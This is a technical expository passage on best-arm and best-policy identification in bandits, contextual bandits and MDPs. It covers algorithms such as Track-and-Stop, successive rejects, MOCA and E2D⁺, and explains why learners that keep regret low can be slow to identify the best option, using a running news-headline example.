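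Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the means, computes the ideal shares for those estimates, and pulls the arm furthest behind its share. Unlucky early rewards could make it neglect a good arm, as happens with the greedy rule. To prevent this, it gives priority to any arm with fewer than √t − K/2 pulls after t rounds.

Its stopping rule is a likelihood-ratio test. The learner compares how well the data fit the estimated means with how well they fit the most plausible means under which another arm is best. For 0/1 rewards, it stops when the logarithm of this ratio exceeds ln(2(K − 1)t/δ). In the two-headline example, if the observed rates equal the true ones, the learner stops after about 2,270 showings of each headline. If the worse headline's rate were 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would stop after about 530 of each, and the site wouldn't need to know the gap in advance.

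The average stopping time matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. Garivier and Kaufmann also ran simulations at δ = 0.1, averaging over 3,000 runs. The table compares Track-and-Stop with two elimination algorithms, one that drops arms using the same likelihood-ratio test and one that drops an arm when its confidence interval lies entirely below the leader's.

| True means | Track-and-Stop | Elimination, likelihood-ratio test | Elimination, confidence intervals |
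|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.43, 0.4 | 4,052 | 4,516 | 9,590 |
| 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19, 0.18 | 1,406 | 3,078 | 3,334 |

Most of the saving comes from the better test in the four-arm example and from the sampling rule in the five-arm example. With five arms, the ideal share of pulls is 34% for the best arm and 25% for the runner-up, but elimination has to pull its last two arms equally often.

The theorem covers only very small δ and assumes a unique best arm. *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) addresses moderate δ for normally distributed rewards. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) modifies Track-and-Stop to handle ties for the best arm if the learner knows how many arms are tied.

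### When the number of rounds is fixed

Sometimes the budget is fixed, so there is no stopping rule to design. A phone choosing a radio channel, for example, can test the candidates only briefly before a call begins. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos give this example in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, where they propose an algorithm called successive rejects.

Successive rejects divides T rounds into K − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each one, however small the difference. By the end of phase k, every surviving arm has had about

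(T − K) / (L·(K + 1 − k))

pulls, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. This uses up the budget while giving more pulls to the arms that are harder to separate.

With the four headlines and 5,000 visitors, L is 1.58. The site shows each headline 789 times and drops the worst. It brings the other three up to 1,052 showings each, drops another, and brings the last two up to 1,578 each. Equal sampling would give each headline 1,250 showings. The main risk is confusing the two headlines whose rates are 0.6 and 0.5. The bound on that risk, exp(−mΔ²), is 3.7 in a million with equal sampling and 0.14 in a million with successive rejects.

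Audibert and colleagues prove that the chance of error is at most

(K(K − 1)/2)·exp(−(T − K)/(L·H₂)).

Here H₂ measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the largest value, over all arms, of an arm's rank divided by its squared gap, where the best arm has rank 1. In the example, H₂ is 2/0.1² = 200. H₂ is at most the sum of 1/Δ² that appears in successive elimination, and at least that sum divided by ln(2K). With two arms, successive rejects samples both equally, which Audibert and colleagues describe as optimal.

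Audibert and colleagues also tried a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm with a bonus of √(a/n) after n pulls of an arm. When a is of order ln T, this is essentially UCB1, and its chance of error falls too slowly. To make that chance exponentially small in T, a has to grow in proportion to T. But the best value of a depends on the gaps, and they could not find a provably reliable way to estimate it during the run. Successive rejects has no such parameter to set.

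It needs to know T in advance. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) calls this a significant downside when each trial is a whole game of unpredictable length, because the tester can't predict how many games will fit into the time available. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, a related method that drops half of the remaining arms in each phase and comes within a doubly logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

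The theory is less complete for fixed budgets than for fixed confidence. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) shows that a fixed-budget problem can be easier than its fixed-confidence counterpart, so results don't carry over directly. Garivier and Kaufmann settled the fixed-confidence case for small δ in 2016, but the exact difficulty of the fixed-budget problem was still open when *Open Problem* (2023) was published.

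### Why low regret gets in the way

All these methods pull bad arms far more often than a low-regret learner would. The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues shows that a learner must do this for its chance of error to fall as fast as possible.

The theorem covers every way of choosing arms and every way of recommending one. Suppose that for some function ε(T), which has nothing to do with the accuracy ε, a learner's expected regret is at most a constant times ε(T) on every bandit with 0/1 rewards. The constant may depend on the bandit. Now take any set of at least three arms whose means are all different and all below 1. Then there is some ordering of those arms, and some constant D, for which

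E[simple regret] ≥ (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(T)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. The lower the regret, the higher this floor on simple regret.

The proof concerns a particular kind of bad luck. Suppose a site has three headlines with click rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and neither the best nor the worst has received a click. The site then cannot use its data to tell these two apart. It would behave the same way if they swapped places, so averaged over the two orderings, it names the best one at most half the time.

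Low regret makes this bad luck more likely. Until someone clicks on the best headline, the site can't rule out that nobody ever will. If nobody ever did, the 0.5 headline would be the best, and the site would lose half a click on average each time it showed the unclicked one instead. A site with regret of order ε(T) on every problem can therefore show such a headline only about ε(T) times, up to a constant. A similar limit applies to the 0.4 headline.

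The chance that the best headline gets no clicks in n showings is 0.4ⁿ, and for the worst headline it is 0.6ⁿ. If the site shows each of these two headlines 2 ln T times before giving up, the chance that neither gets a click is 0.24 to the power 2 ln T, which equals T^−2.85. If it shows each of them T/3 times, the chance is 0.24 to the power T/3, which is much smaller for large T.

This argument also explains the theorem's conditions. There must be a third arm so that the site has something better to show than the two dead headlines. No arm can have a mean of 1, because such an arm never fails. The theorem guarantees only that some ordering of the arms is bad, because a site that always shows and recommends the first headline will be right whenever that headline is the best.

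The best possible regret on a fixed problem is of order ln T. Putting ε(T) = ln T into the theorem gives a lower bound of (Δ/2)·T^−D on simple regret, so simple regret falls no faster than a power of T. With equal sampling, it falls exponentially, at least as fast as exp(−Δ²T/K) up to a constant. To get the fastest asymptotic rate, a learner must pull every arm a number of times proportional to T, but a learner with the lowest regret pulls each inferior arm a number of times proportional to ln T, a share of all pulls that shrinks to zero as T grows.

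Learners with logarithmic regret can still differ in how quickly their recommendations improve. Bubeck and colleagues analyse a learner that runs UCB1 and then recommends the arm it has pulled most often. For large enough T, its simple regret after T pulls is at most of order 1/T². Making the exploration bonus √2 times as large roughly doubles the bound on regret but improves the bound on simple regret to order 1/T⁶.

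The running example has only two arms, so the theorem doesn't formally apply to it, but Garivier and Kaufmann's inequality does. The alternative to rule out is the one from the Lai–Robbins proof, in which the worse headline's rate is really just above 0.6. For this, the site needs

E[N] ≥ ln(1/δ)/kl(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 49 ln(1/δ) ≈ 680

showings of the worse headline. A learner with the lowest possible regret shows it only about 49 ln T times in T rounds, so T has to be about 1/δ, or a million rounds.

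Over those million rounds, the low-regret learner loses about 68 clicks. Equal sampling loses 138 clicks but produces its answer after 2,760 visitors, about 360 times sooner. The table compares the two at other confidence levels. It lists a sufficient number of rounds for equal sampling with a known gap and a necessary number for the low-regret learner.

| Chance of error δ | Rounds, equal sampling | Rounds, low-regret learner |
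|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,380 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,840 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,760 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 4,140 | 1,000,000,000 |

At one error in a thousand, the low-regret learner isn't clearly worse. Bubeck and colleagues likewise say their theorem should be read as a statement about large T. For moderate T, a low-regret sampling rule can give better recommendations than equal sampling, especially when there are many arms. With 20 arms, equal sampling gives each only a twentieth of the pulls, while an upper confidence bound algorithm soon concentrates on the few that might be best.

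In simulations with 20 arms, averaged over 10,000 runs, equal sampling could do well for the first 80 or so rounds, but after that the upper confidence bound algorithm was ahead. In theory, equal sampling must eventually overtake it again, but this never appeared in the simulations because by then the simple regret would usually be too small for a computer to register. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to use a low-regret learner when δ must be tiny, but a weak one when the budget is modest and there are many arms. Like the upper confidence bound algorithm, successive rejects concentrates on the better arms, but it keeps the exponential rate.

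### How a bad stopping rule shows

The most common mistake in a PAC design is to check the data repeatedly with a test designed to be used once. Suppose two headlines are equally good and a site compares them with an ordinary 5% significance test. If it tests once, it declares a winner 5% of the time. If it tests at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it declares a winner about 19% of the time. If it keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to declare a winner, because the difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. When the true gap is tiny but not zero, the site usually stops because of noise and picks the worse headline almost half the time.

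This is why successive elimination has t² inside its logarithm. The allowance for error at each check shrinks like 1/t², so the allowances for infinitely many checks still add up to less than δ. Track-and-Stop's threshold grows with t for the same reason. In the running example, the threshold for the log-likelihood ratio is 22.9 by the time the site stops, compared with ln(1/δ) = 13.8. This increase accounts for most of the difference between 2,270 showings of each headline and 1,380.

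A designer can look for this mistake by simulating problems with known means and counting the wrong answers. If the error rate is above δ and the errors come mostly from runs that stopped early, the threshold is probably too low. This works at δ = 0.1, but at δ = 0.000001 even a million runs would contain only about one error, so the designer has to rely on the proof. Stopping rules with proofs tend to stop later than necessary. Garivier and Kaufmann found in simulations that even a threshold lower than their theory allows was too conservative.

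Pairing a sound stopping rule with a low-regret sampling rule creates a different problem, which is that the test may run for a very long time. The stopping rule in Track-and-Stop still keeps the error below δ however the learner chooses its arms. If observed click rates equal the true ones and δ is 0.000001, equal sampling stops after about 4,500 visitors in all, and UCB1 stops after about 29,000. A learner that shows the worse headline exactly 49 ln t times never stops, because its evidence grows like ln t and the threshold, ln(2t/δ), stays 14.5 above it.

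## When good policies teach too little: problems with states and contexts

In a plain bandit, a learner that needs more data on an arm can pull it. In a Markov decision process, the learner first has to reach the state where it can try the action, and the policies with the highest rewards may rarely visit that state. Keeping regret low can then delay identification by a large factor, even when δ is moderate.

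### A state that good play rarely reaches

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, give an example with two steps per episode. The learner starts in state s₀ and chooses between a good action and a bad one. The good action gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁ with probability 1 − p and to s₂ with probability p. The bad action gives no reward and always leads to s₂. Each of s₁ and s₂ is a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the other does so with a slightly higher probability, 0.5 + Δ₁ in s₁ and 0.5 + Δ₂ in s₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.1, s₁ and s₂ are each a copy of the two-headline problem.

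The learner has to find the better arm in both states to identify the best policy. For an error probability of one in a million, equal sampling with a known gap takes about 2,760 visits to each state. With p = 0.01, the good action leads to s₂ in only about one episode in 100, so a learner that always takes it needs about 276,000 episodes. A learner that uses the bad action to reach s₂ finishes both states in about 5,520 episodes.

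Deliberately choosing the bad first action adds 1 to the regret each time, because the two states are worth the same and the learner gives up the reward in s₀. The fast learner's total regret is about 3,000, roughly 11 times the slow learner's 276, but it finishes 50 times sooner.

The general result covers any learner whose expected regret after T episodes is at most C₁T^α + C₂ on every problem, for some α below 1. In the example, this also limits the number of bad first actions, since each costs 1. The expected number of visits to s₂ is therefore at most

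pT + C₁T^α + C₂.

By the bandit lower bound, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ₂² visits. If most of them have to come from the first term, then

T ≥ order log(1/δ)/(pΔ₂²).

A learner that is free to choose suboptimal actions needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ₂² episodes for s₂, without the factor 1/p. Both learners also need on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ₁² episodes for s₁.

The condition on the first term matters in numerical examples. A learner with a regret limit of √T can take 100 bad first actions in 10,000 episodes, which produce as many visits to s₂ as the good action does. If it took as many bad first actions as the limit allows, it would reach 2,760 visits after about 228,000 episodes instead of 276,000. With a limit of 10√T, it would need only about 51,000. Wagenmaker and colleagues' formal theorem therefore requires log(1/δ)/Δ₂² to be large compared with C₂ and, for α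 = 1/2, with C₁²/p. In practice, an optimistic learner is unlikely to take this many bad first actions, because it stops taking a first action once that action is clearly bad.

A wrong choice in s₂ reduces the average reward per episode by only pΔ₂ = 0.001. A user who accepts a gap of 0.01 doesn't need to learn anything about s₂, so the example matters only to someone who wants the best policy or one very close to it.

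### A longer chain of rare states

In a second example, Wagenmaker and colleagues make the difference exponential. The best first action pays 1 and leads to one of S states, reaching state i with probability about 2⁻ⁱ. Each of the S other first actions pays nothing and leads to one particular state. In each of those states, the best action pays 1 with probability 0.9, and each of the S others does so with probability 0.1.

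A wrong action in state i lowers the value of the policy by about 0.8 × 2⁻ⁱ. To get within ε of the best policy, the learner has to be right in every state where this loss is above ε, and the best first action reaches the rarest of these with a probability of order ε. There are S + 1 actions to compare there, so the learner needs order S·log(1/δ) visits. For small ε, but no smaller than 2^−S, a low-regret learner therefore needs order

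S·log(1/δ)/ε

episodes. MOCA, the algorithm that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose, finds the best policy in a number of episodes that is polynomial in S and, for ε up to 1/3, doesn't depend on ε.

With 20 states and δ = 0.05, the bandit lower bound requires about 25 visits to the rarest state. The best first action leads there about once in a million episodes, so getting those visits through that action takes more than 26 million episodes. By choosing the other first actions, a learner could visit each of the 20 states 25 times in 500 episodes.

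### How MOCA explores

MOCA, short for Monte Carlo action elimination, applies the elimination idea from bandits to every state. Its main steps are:

1. Estimate how easily each state can be reached at each step of the episode. Ignore any state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least about ε/(2H²S), because it hardly affects any policy's value.
2. Start with the last step of the episode. Set an artificial reward of 1 for trying an action whose value is still uncertain and 0 for everything else. Run a low-regret algorithm on this reward, and keep the policies it plays.
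3. Replay those policies to collect data, and discard every action whose average reward is too far below the best.
4. Move one step earlier and repeat. After trying an action at this step, follow the actions already chosen for the later steps.

Step 2 can use a low-regret algorithm even though such an algorithm neglects s₂ in the first example. It neglects s₂ only because the first action that leads there is bad under the real reward. Under the artificial reward, that action becomes the best one whenever s₂ is the state that needs more data.

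MOCA works backwards because the value of an action depends on what the learner does afterwards. Once the later actions are fixed, each state at the current step is an ordinary bandit. The learner tries an action, plays to the end of the episode and records the total reward from that point on, so it doesn't need a model of the transitions.

A learner needs less precise estimates in states it can rarely reach. Suppose that W is the highest probability with which any policy can reach a state. A local error there lowers a policy's value by at most W times the error's size, so the learner can tolerate a local error of about ε/W. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of W²/ε² visits, and each visit takes about 1/W episodes, so the learner needs on the order of W/ε² episodes. A state that it can reach at most 1% of the time therefore requires about 1/100 as many episodes as one it can always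 reach.

Exploring many states one at a time would still be wasteful. To keep the total error below ε, the learner would have to allow each state only a very small share of it, and the number of episodes would grow like S³. MOCA instead groups states that the same policies can reach with similar probability and collects their data together. It also starts with a loose tolerance and halves it repeatedly, stopping early if only one action is left in every state.

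### Gap-visitation complexity

The number of episodes MOCA needs depends on how large the gaps are and how easily the learner can reach the states where they occur. Wagenmaker and colleagues combine these in a quantity they call the gap-visitation complexity. Its ingredients are:

- wₕ^π(s,a), the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a;
- Wₕ(s), the highest probability with which any policy reaches s at step h;
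- Δₕ(s,a), the reward lost by taking a in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The best action, if it is unique, counts as if it had the runner-up's gap.

The gap-visitation complexity is then

C(ε) = Σₕ min over π of max over (s,a) of min{1/(wₕ^π(s,a)·Δₕ(s,a)²), Wₕ(s)²/(wₕ^π(s,a)·ε²)} + H²·n(ε)/ε².

The first fraction is the number of episodes needed to detect a gap when exploring with policy π. The second replaces it when the gap is too small to matter at accuracy ε. The maximum is reached at the state and action that take longest, and the minimum over π is reached by the exploration policy that gets through them fastest. In the last term, n(ε) counts the combinations of step, state and action for which Wₕ(s)·Δₕ(s,a) is at most 3ε. The learner can't eliminate these with few episodes, so it has to measure them well enough to keep their combined error small.

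If each state has a unique best action and the learner wants the exact best policy, the formula simplifies to

C* = Σₕ min over π of max over s of (1/wₕ^π(s)) × (sum of 1/Δₕ(s,a)² over the inferior actions),

where wₕ^π(s) is the probability of reaching s. In the first example, the first step contributes 1, because the bad first action has a gap of 1. For the second step, the best exploration policy takes the bad first action about half the time, so it reaches each of the two states with probability 0.5. This contributes 100/0.5 = 200, and C* is 201. If the learner always took the good first action, the second step would contribute 100/0.01 = 10,000.

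MOCA needs at most order C(ε)·H²·log(1/δ) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows only like 1/ε. In a plain bandit, C* is the sum of 1/Δ² that appears in successive elimination. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct MDPs on which no algorithm can identify the best policy in fewer than order C*·log(1/δ) episodes, apart from factors of H. But C* isn't always the right measure. If a state is easy to reach but good policies never visit it, finding a good policy doesn't require learning how to act there, yet MOCA learns it anyway.

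The additional term can also be large. For states that are easy to reach, the guarantee for MOCA's exploration routine is of order S³A²H⁴·log³(1/δ) episodes. In the second example with 20 states, S³A²H⁴ alone is about 56 million, more than the 26 million episodes a low-regret learner needs. With 40 states, the same product is about 1.7 billion, while the low-regret learner needs more than 50 trillion episodes. MOCA may do much better than its guarantee, but its proven advantage is for large problems.

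### Linear problems and newer algorithms

Andrew Wagenmaker and Kevin Jamieson extended this work to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, so data from one state give information about others. They show that low-regret algorithms can again miss the best instance-dependent rate, and propose PEDEL, an algorithm that eliminates whole policies instead of single actions. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) points out that PEDEL has to list every deterministic policy, which is impractical in all but the smallest MDPs.

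Kone and Jamieson's own algorithm, PIPS, avoids the list by sampling. In each episode, it finds the best policy under its current estimates. It then draws random MDPs that are plausible given the data until it finds one with a different best policy, and shifts its exploration towards the states and actions where this challenger MDP differs most from the estimates. In the first example, a typical challenger would swap the two arms in s₂, so PIPS would learn to take the bad first action to check.

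This resembles Track-and-Stop and has a similar guarantee. As δ goes to zero, the average number of episodes matches the lower bound for the particular MDP. The theorem assumes normally distributed rewards and a unique best policy. In simulations, Kone and Jamieson compared PIPS with three algorithms built on optimism or random sampling of plausible models. They ran all four without stopping rules and measured how often each recommended the best policy. PIPS had its largest advantage in an environment adapted from Wagenmaker and colleagues' work, where optimistic algorithms reach some states with exponentially small probability.

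Kone and Jamieson's optimality result covers only exact identification, leaving open the case of ε above zero and tight guarantees for moderate δ. It is also hard to say which existing algorithm is best. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) describes the algorithms' upper bounds as incomparable, meaning none is lower than the others on every problem.

### Contexts the learner can't choose

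In a contextual bandit, the contexts arrive at random, so the learner can't choose to see the ones it knows least about. But keeping regret low still limits which actions it tries in each context. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) uses the following problem to show how much this limit can matter.

There are m equally likely contexts, two actions, and m policies to choose from. Policy i takes action 1 in context i and action 0 in all the others. Policy 1 is the best because, in every context, the action it takes earns Δ on average and the other action earns 0, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Any other policy i makes the wrong choice in two contexts, 1 and i, so its gap is 2Δ/m.

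To be confident in policy 1, the learner has to rule out worlds in which another policy is best. One such world is the same as the real one, except that action 1 in context i earns slightly more than 2Δ, which makes policy i the best. The learner can only rule this out by taking action 1 in context i, where it actually earns nothing. That takes order log(1/δ)/Δ² attempts, each of which costs Δ. The learner has to do this in all m − 1 contexts other than context 1, so its regret is at least of order

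m·log(1/δ)/Δ.

Now suppose that the learner's regret is at most √(2αT) on every problem and for every T. It can't lose this much until T is at least of order

m²·log²(1/δ)/(αΔ²).

In the minimax-optimal algorithms that Li and colleagues consider, α is about log m. A learner that doesn't need to keep regret low can instead choose its actions by tossing a coin, and will have enough data after on the order of m·log(m/δ)/Δ² rounds.

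For Δ = 1 and a fixed δ, the two rates are m²/log m and m·log m. With m = 1,000, these are about 145,000 and 6,900, a ratio of 21. Including the constants reduces the proven ratio to about two. With δ = 0.1, Li and colleagues' lower bound for the low-regret learner is about 74,000 rounds, and a rough calculation gives about 37,000 for a coin-tossing learner that knows Δ. The proven ratio grows almost in proportion to m and is about 80 at m = 100,000.

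Identifying a good policy in a contextual bandit can also take fewer rounds than running a separate best-arm test for each context. If the learner may choose any action in any context, separate tests take order CA·log(1/δ)/ε² rounds for C contexts and A actions. Li and colleagues show that order A·(C + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, ignoring other logarithms, because the policy only has to do well on average over the contexts. With 1,000 contexts and δ = 0.000001, this reduces the factor that multiplies A/ε² from about 13,800 to about 1,014.

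### The decision-estimation coefficient

The outcome in each of these examples depends on whether high-reward policies also provide the data the learner needs. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) turns this into a general measure that covers bandits, contextual bandits and MDPs.

Start with a class of models, each of which is a possible description of the environment. A model M gives a distribution M(π) for what the learner will observe if it plays policy π. It also gives the policy's gap, Δ_M(π). To measure how easily data can distinguish two models, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance,

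D²(P,Q) = Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where the sum is over possible observations x. For a click rate of 0.5 and one of 0.6, D² is about 0.01, or roughly Δ². The learner can reliably tell two models apart after about 1/D² observations, which is the familiar 1/Δ².

The coefficient for regret takes the form of a game. Fix a reference model M₀, such as the learner's current estimate, and a small radius η. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An opponent then picks the model under which p has the largest average gap, but only from models that are hard to distinguish from M₀ using data from p:

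DEC for regret = min over p of max over M of E_{π∼p}[Δ_M(π)], subject to E_{π∼p}[D²(M(π), M₀(π))] ≤ η².

If the learner puts all its weight on policies that look good under M₀, it gets little information, so the opponent has many models to choose from. Spreading the weight widely leaves the opponent fewer models, but the learner then plays worse policies.

A PAC learner can use different policies for these two purposes, with p for the recommendation and q for exploration:

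DEC for PAC = min over p and q of max over M of E_{π∼p}[Δ_M(π)], subject to E_{π∼q}[D²(M(π), M₀(π))] ≤ η².

This coefficient can't be larger than the one for regret, because the learner can always set q = p, which turns the second game into the first.

In both cases, the final coefficient is the largest value over all reference models, including mixtures of models in the class. Foster and colleagues prove that minimax regret over T rounds is at least about T times the regret coefficient at a radius of order 1/√T. For PAC learning, the smallest achievable gap after T rounds is at least about the PAC coefficient at the same radius. Their algorithms achieve upper bounds of the same form, up to logarithmic factors, but with a larger radius of about √(log N/T) for a class of N models. Whether the larger radius is necessary depends on the class.

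For a plain bandit with K arms, both coefficients are of order η√K. This gives √(KT) regret and K/ε² rounds for identification, so separating p from q doesn't help in the worst case.

### Exploring with one distribution and recommending another

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, E2D⁺ (Estimation-to-Decisions), comes in one version for regret and another for PAC learning. The PAC version begins with an exploration phase. In each round, the learner:

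1. estimates the model from all the data so far;
2. solves the PAC game with this estimate as the reference model, which gives a pair of distributions p and q;
3. plays a policy drawn from q, and saves p as a possible recommendation.

Some of the saved recommendations may be bad. The estimation method keeps the total error over all rounds small, but the estimate in any one round can still be far off. If the true model is outside the radius in that round, the game doesn't include it, and p may do badly under that model. With the radius that Foster and colleagues choose, the true model is inside it in at least half of the rounds, but the learner doesn't know which rounds those are.

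A second phase finds a good round. The learner picks a few exploration rounds at random. If it picks six, the chance that all of them are bad is at most 1 in 64. For each one, it plays that round's q many more times and fits a new model to the resulting data. Then it recommends the p from the round whose original estimate is closest to its new model. With six candidates, the rounds are split equally among exploration and the six tests, so exploration gets a seventh of them. This weakens the guarantee by a constant or logarithmic factor but doesn't change the rate.

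With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap of the recommended distribution is at most the PAC coefficient at the enlarged radius. This guarantee concerns the number of rounds and does not bound the time it takes to compute a solution to the game.

### When only one action reveals the rewards

The two coefficients can have different rates, so the conflict between regret and identification affects even the worst case. Suppose the news site can't record clicks on the headlines it shows, but it can show a visitor a survey instead. The survey earns no clicks but reveals whether that visitor would have clicked on each headline. If the better headline has a click rate of 0.6, each survey loses 0.6 clicks on average compared with showing that headline.

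A learner that only has to name a good headline can survey every visitor. After n surveys, it can detect gaps of about 1/√n, so it needs on the order of 1/ε² visitors. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 visitors, ignoring the dependence on δ.

A learner that wants low regret has to limit the surveys. If it uses n of them and then shows the headline that looks better, its regret over T visitors is at most about

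n + T/√n,

ignoring constants. The first term is the cost of the surveys, and the second is the cost of gaps that were too small for the surveys to detect. The sum is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

No learner can improve on this rate. In each of two possible worlds, the headlines' click rates differ by T^(−1/3), but a different headline is ahead. The learner needs order T^(2/3) surveys to tell the worlds apart, and loses order T^(2/3) clicks by running them. With far fewer surveys, it will show the wrong headline to a large share of visitors in at least one world, and lose order T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3) clicks there. For a million visitors, T^(2/3) is 10,000. If the site could see clicks on its headlines, the corresponding figure would be √T = 1,000.

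The decision-estimation coefficient explains both rates. Suppose p gives the survey a share x of the rounds. This adds about x to the regret per round, and a gap of Δ provides xΔ² of information on average. The opponent can therefore choose any gap up to about η/√x, so the learner's regret per round is about x + η/√x. The best x is of order η^(2/3), and so is the regret coefficient. At η = 1/√T, the regret over T rounds is of order T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). In the PAC game, q can put all its weight on the survey. The opponent's gap is then at most about η, so the coefficient is of order η and identification takes order 1/ε² rounds.

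Foster and colleagues' lower bounds assume that the learner sees the reward of every policy it plays, so hidden clicks require the direct argument. But the T^(2/3) rate can also arise when the site sees its clicks. If it has very many headlines, trying them one by one adds more regret than using surveys. The rate applies, up to logarithms, once there are at least about T^(1/3) headlines, or 100 for a million visitors.

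A learner that keeps its regret at order T^(2/3) for every T can use only order T^(2/3) surveys in its first T rounds. It needs order 1/ε² surveys to reach accuracy ε, so identification takes order 1/ε³ rounds. With ε = 0.01, that is about a million rounds, compared with about 10,000 if it surveyed in every round. A learner that knows T in advance can avoid this delay by doing all its surveys first.

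### Where low regret is still enough

This worst-case separation doesn't occur in tabular MDPs, where the learner observes every state and reward along its path and can store separate estimates for each state and action. Regret of order √(H³SAT) gives the played policies an average gap of order √(H³SA/T). This gap falls to ε after order H³SA/ε² episodes, which depends on H, S, A and ε in the same way as the lower bound for identification. Low-regret learners are therefore minimax-optimal for PAC learning in these problems, and they do worse only on particular instances.

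The first example fits this pattern. To find the better arm in s₂, the learner needs an accuracy ε slightly below pΔ₂ = 0.001. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the worst-case rate 1/ε² allows about a million episodes. A low-regret learner needs far fewer, 1/(pΔ₂²) = 10,000, but a learner that deliberately plays badly needs only 1/Δ₂² = 100.

Zamir and colleagues derive an identification algorithm from their low-regret one. It matches the full lower bound, up to constants, when δ is at least exp(−SAH) and ε is at most 1/(S·log²(eHSA)). With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, ε has to be below about 0.0008, while the total reward in an episode can be as high as 10. At larger values of ε, other terms in their bound for the algorithm can dominate.

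MOCA's worst-case guarantee is weaker. Wagenmaker and colleagues put it above the lower bound by a factor of about H², which is 100 with ten steps per episode, and by additional logarithmic factors. They think a sharper analysis that uses the variance of the rewards might reduce the H² factor. For now, MOCA has the better guarantee when good policies rarely visit states that matter for the answer, while a converted low-regret algorithm has the better one when the problem may be among the hardest of its size.

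## Turning a low-regret learner into one final policy

A low-regret learner plays good policies most of the time, but it doesn't output a single final policy. The simplest way to get one is to draw one of the played policies at random. This online-to-batch conversion works with any low-regret algorithm, but it requires a very large number of samples when the chosen policy must be good with high probability.

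### Drawing a played policy at random

Run the learner for K rounds, pick one of those rounds with equal probability, and recommend the policy played in it. Averaged over the draw, the gap of the recommendation is

(Δ(π₁) + … + Δ(π_K))/K = R(K)/K.

Chi Jin and colleagues suggested this conversion for MDPs in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018). It gives a finite sample complexity whenever regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

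Suppose the expected regret is at most √(CK), where C depends on the size of the problem. For UCB-VI, C is about H³SA, ignoring logarithms. The expected gap of the recommendation is then at most √(C/K). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε, so

P(Δ(π̂) > ε) ≤ √(C/K)/ε.

The right-hand side equals δ when K = C/(ε²δ²), which is 40,000·C rounds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of 1/δ, as C·ln(1/δ)/ε², it would be about 300·C. Halving δ quadruples the number of rounds with the random draw, but would add only about 69·C rounds under logarithmic growth.

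Replacing Markov's inequality with a sharper one wouldn't help here. A learner could play the best policy in most rounds and a policy with a gap just above ε in slightly more than a fraction δ of rounds. Its regret is about δεK, which stays below √(CK) until K reaches C/(ε²δ²). Up to that point, the learner satisfies the regret bound, but a random draw from its policies has a gap above ε with probability greater than δ. A regret bound that holds with higher probability wouldn't help either, because the failure comes from the draw.

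In the two-headline example, a random draw recommends the worse headline with a probability equal to its share of the showings. If the site has shown it 680 times in a million, the probability is about 1 in 1,500. Reducing this risk to one in a million would take about a billion visitors, compared with 2,760 for equal sampling. The site would do better to recommend the headline it has shown most often. But in an MDP, the learner may play a different policy in almost every episode, so there may be no clear most-played policy.

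### Why the last policy isn't safe

A regret bound does not justify recommending the last policy played over one drawn at random, even though the learner chose the last one with the most data. The bound limits a sum over rounds and barely constrains any single term. If a low-regret learner is changed to play the worst possible policy in round K, its regret rises by at most H, which is negligible next to √(CK) when K is large, yet the last policy is the worst one available.

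The learner described earlier, whose gap is 0.5 in rounds numbered by perfect squares, has the same problem. After a million rounds, its last policy has a gap of 0.5, because a million is a perfect square. A policy drawn at random from those rounds would have that gap with a probability of only 1 in 1,000.

Optimistic learners can fail in this way because they sometimes play a policy only to learn more about it. In the earlier example, UCB1 chose the worse headline for the next visitor because the site had shown it less often. If the site stopped after that visitor and recommended the last headline shown, it would recommend the worse one, even though its data favoured the other.

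### A mixture of policies and a single good policy

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) describes the output of the conversion as a mixture of all K played policies. A user can draw a new policy from this mixture every round, or draw one and keep it. Suppose 90% of the played policies are optimal and the other 10% have a gap of 1, so the mixture has a gap of 0.1. A user who draws every round loses 0.1 per round on average, while one who draws once has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 1 in every round.

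A user who keeps redrawing a policy from the mixture avoids the 1/δ² factor. Whenever the regret bound holds, the mixture's gap is at most the bound divided by K, so on the order of C·log(1/δ)/ε² rounds are enough. But this user has to store every policy the learner played and will still sometimes play bad ones. That may be acceptable for choosing headlines, but much less so for choosing treatments.

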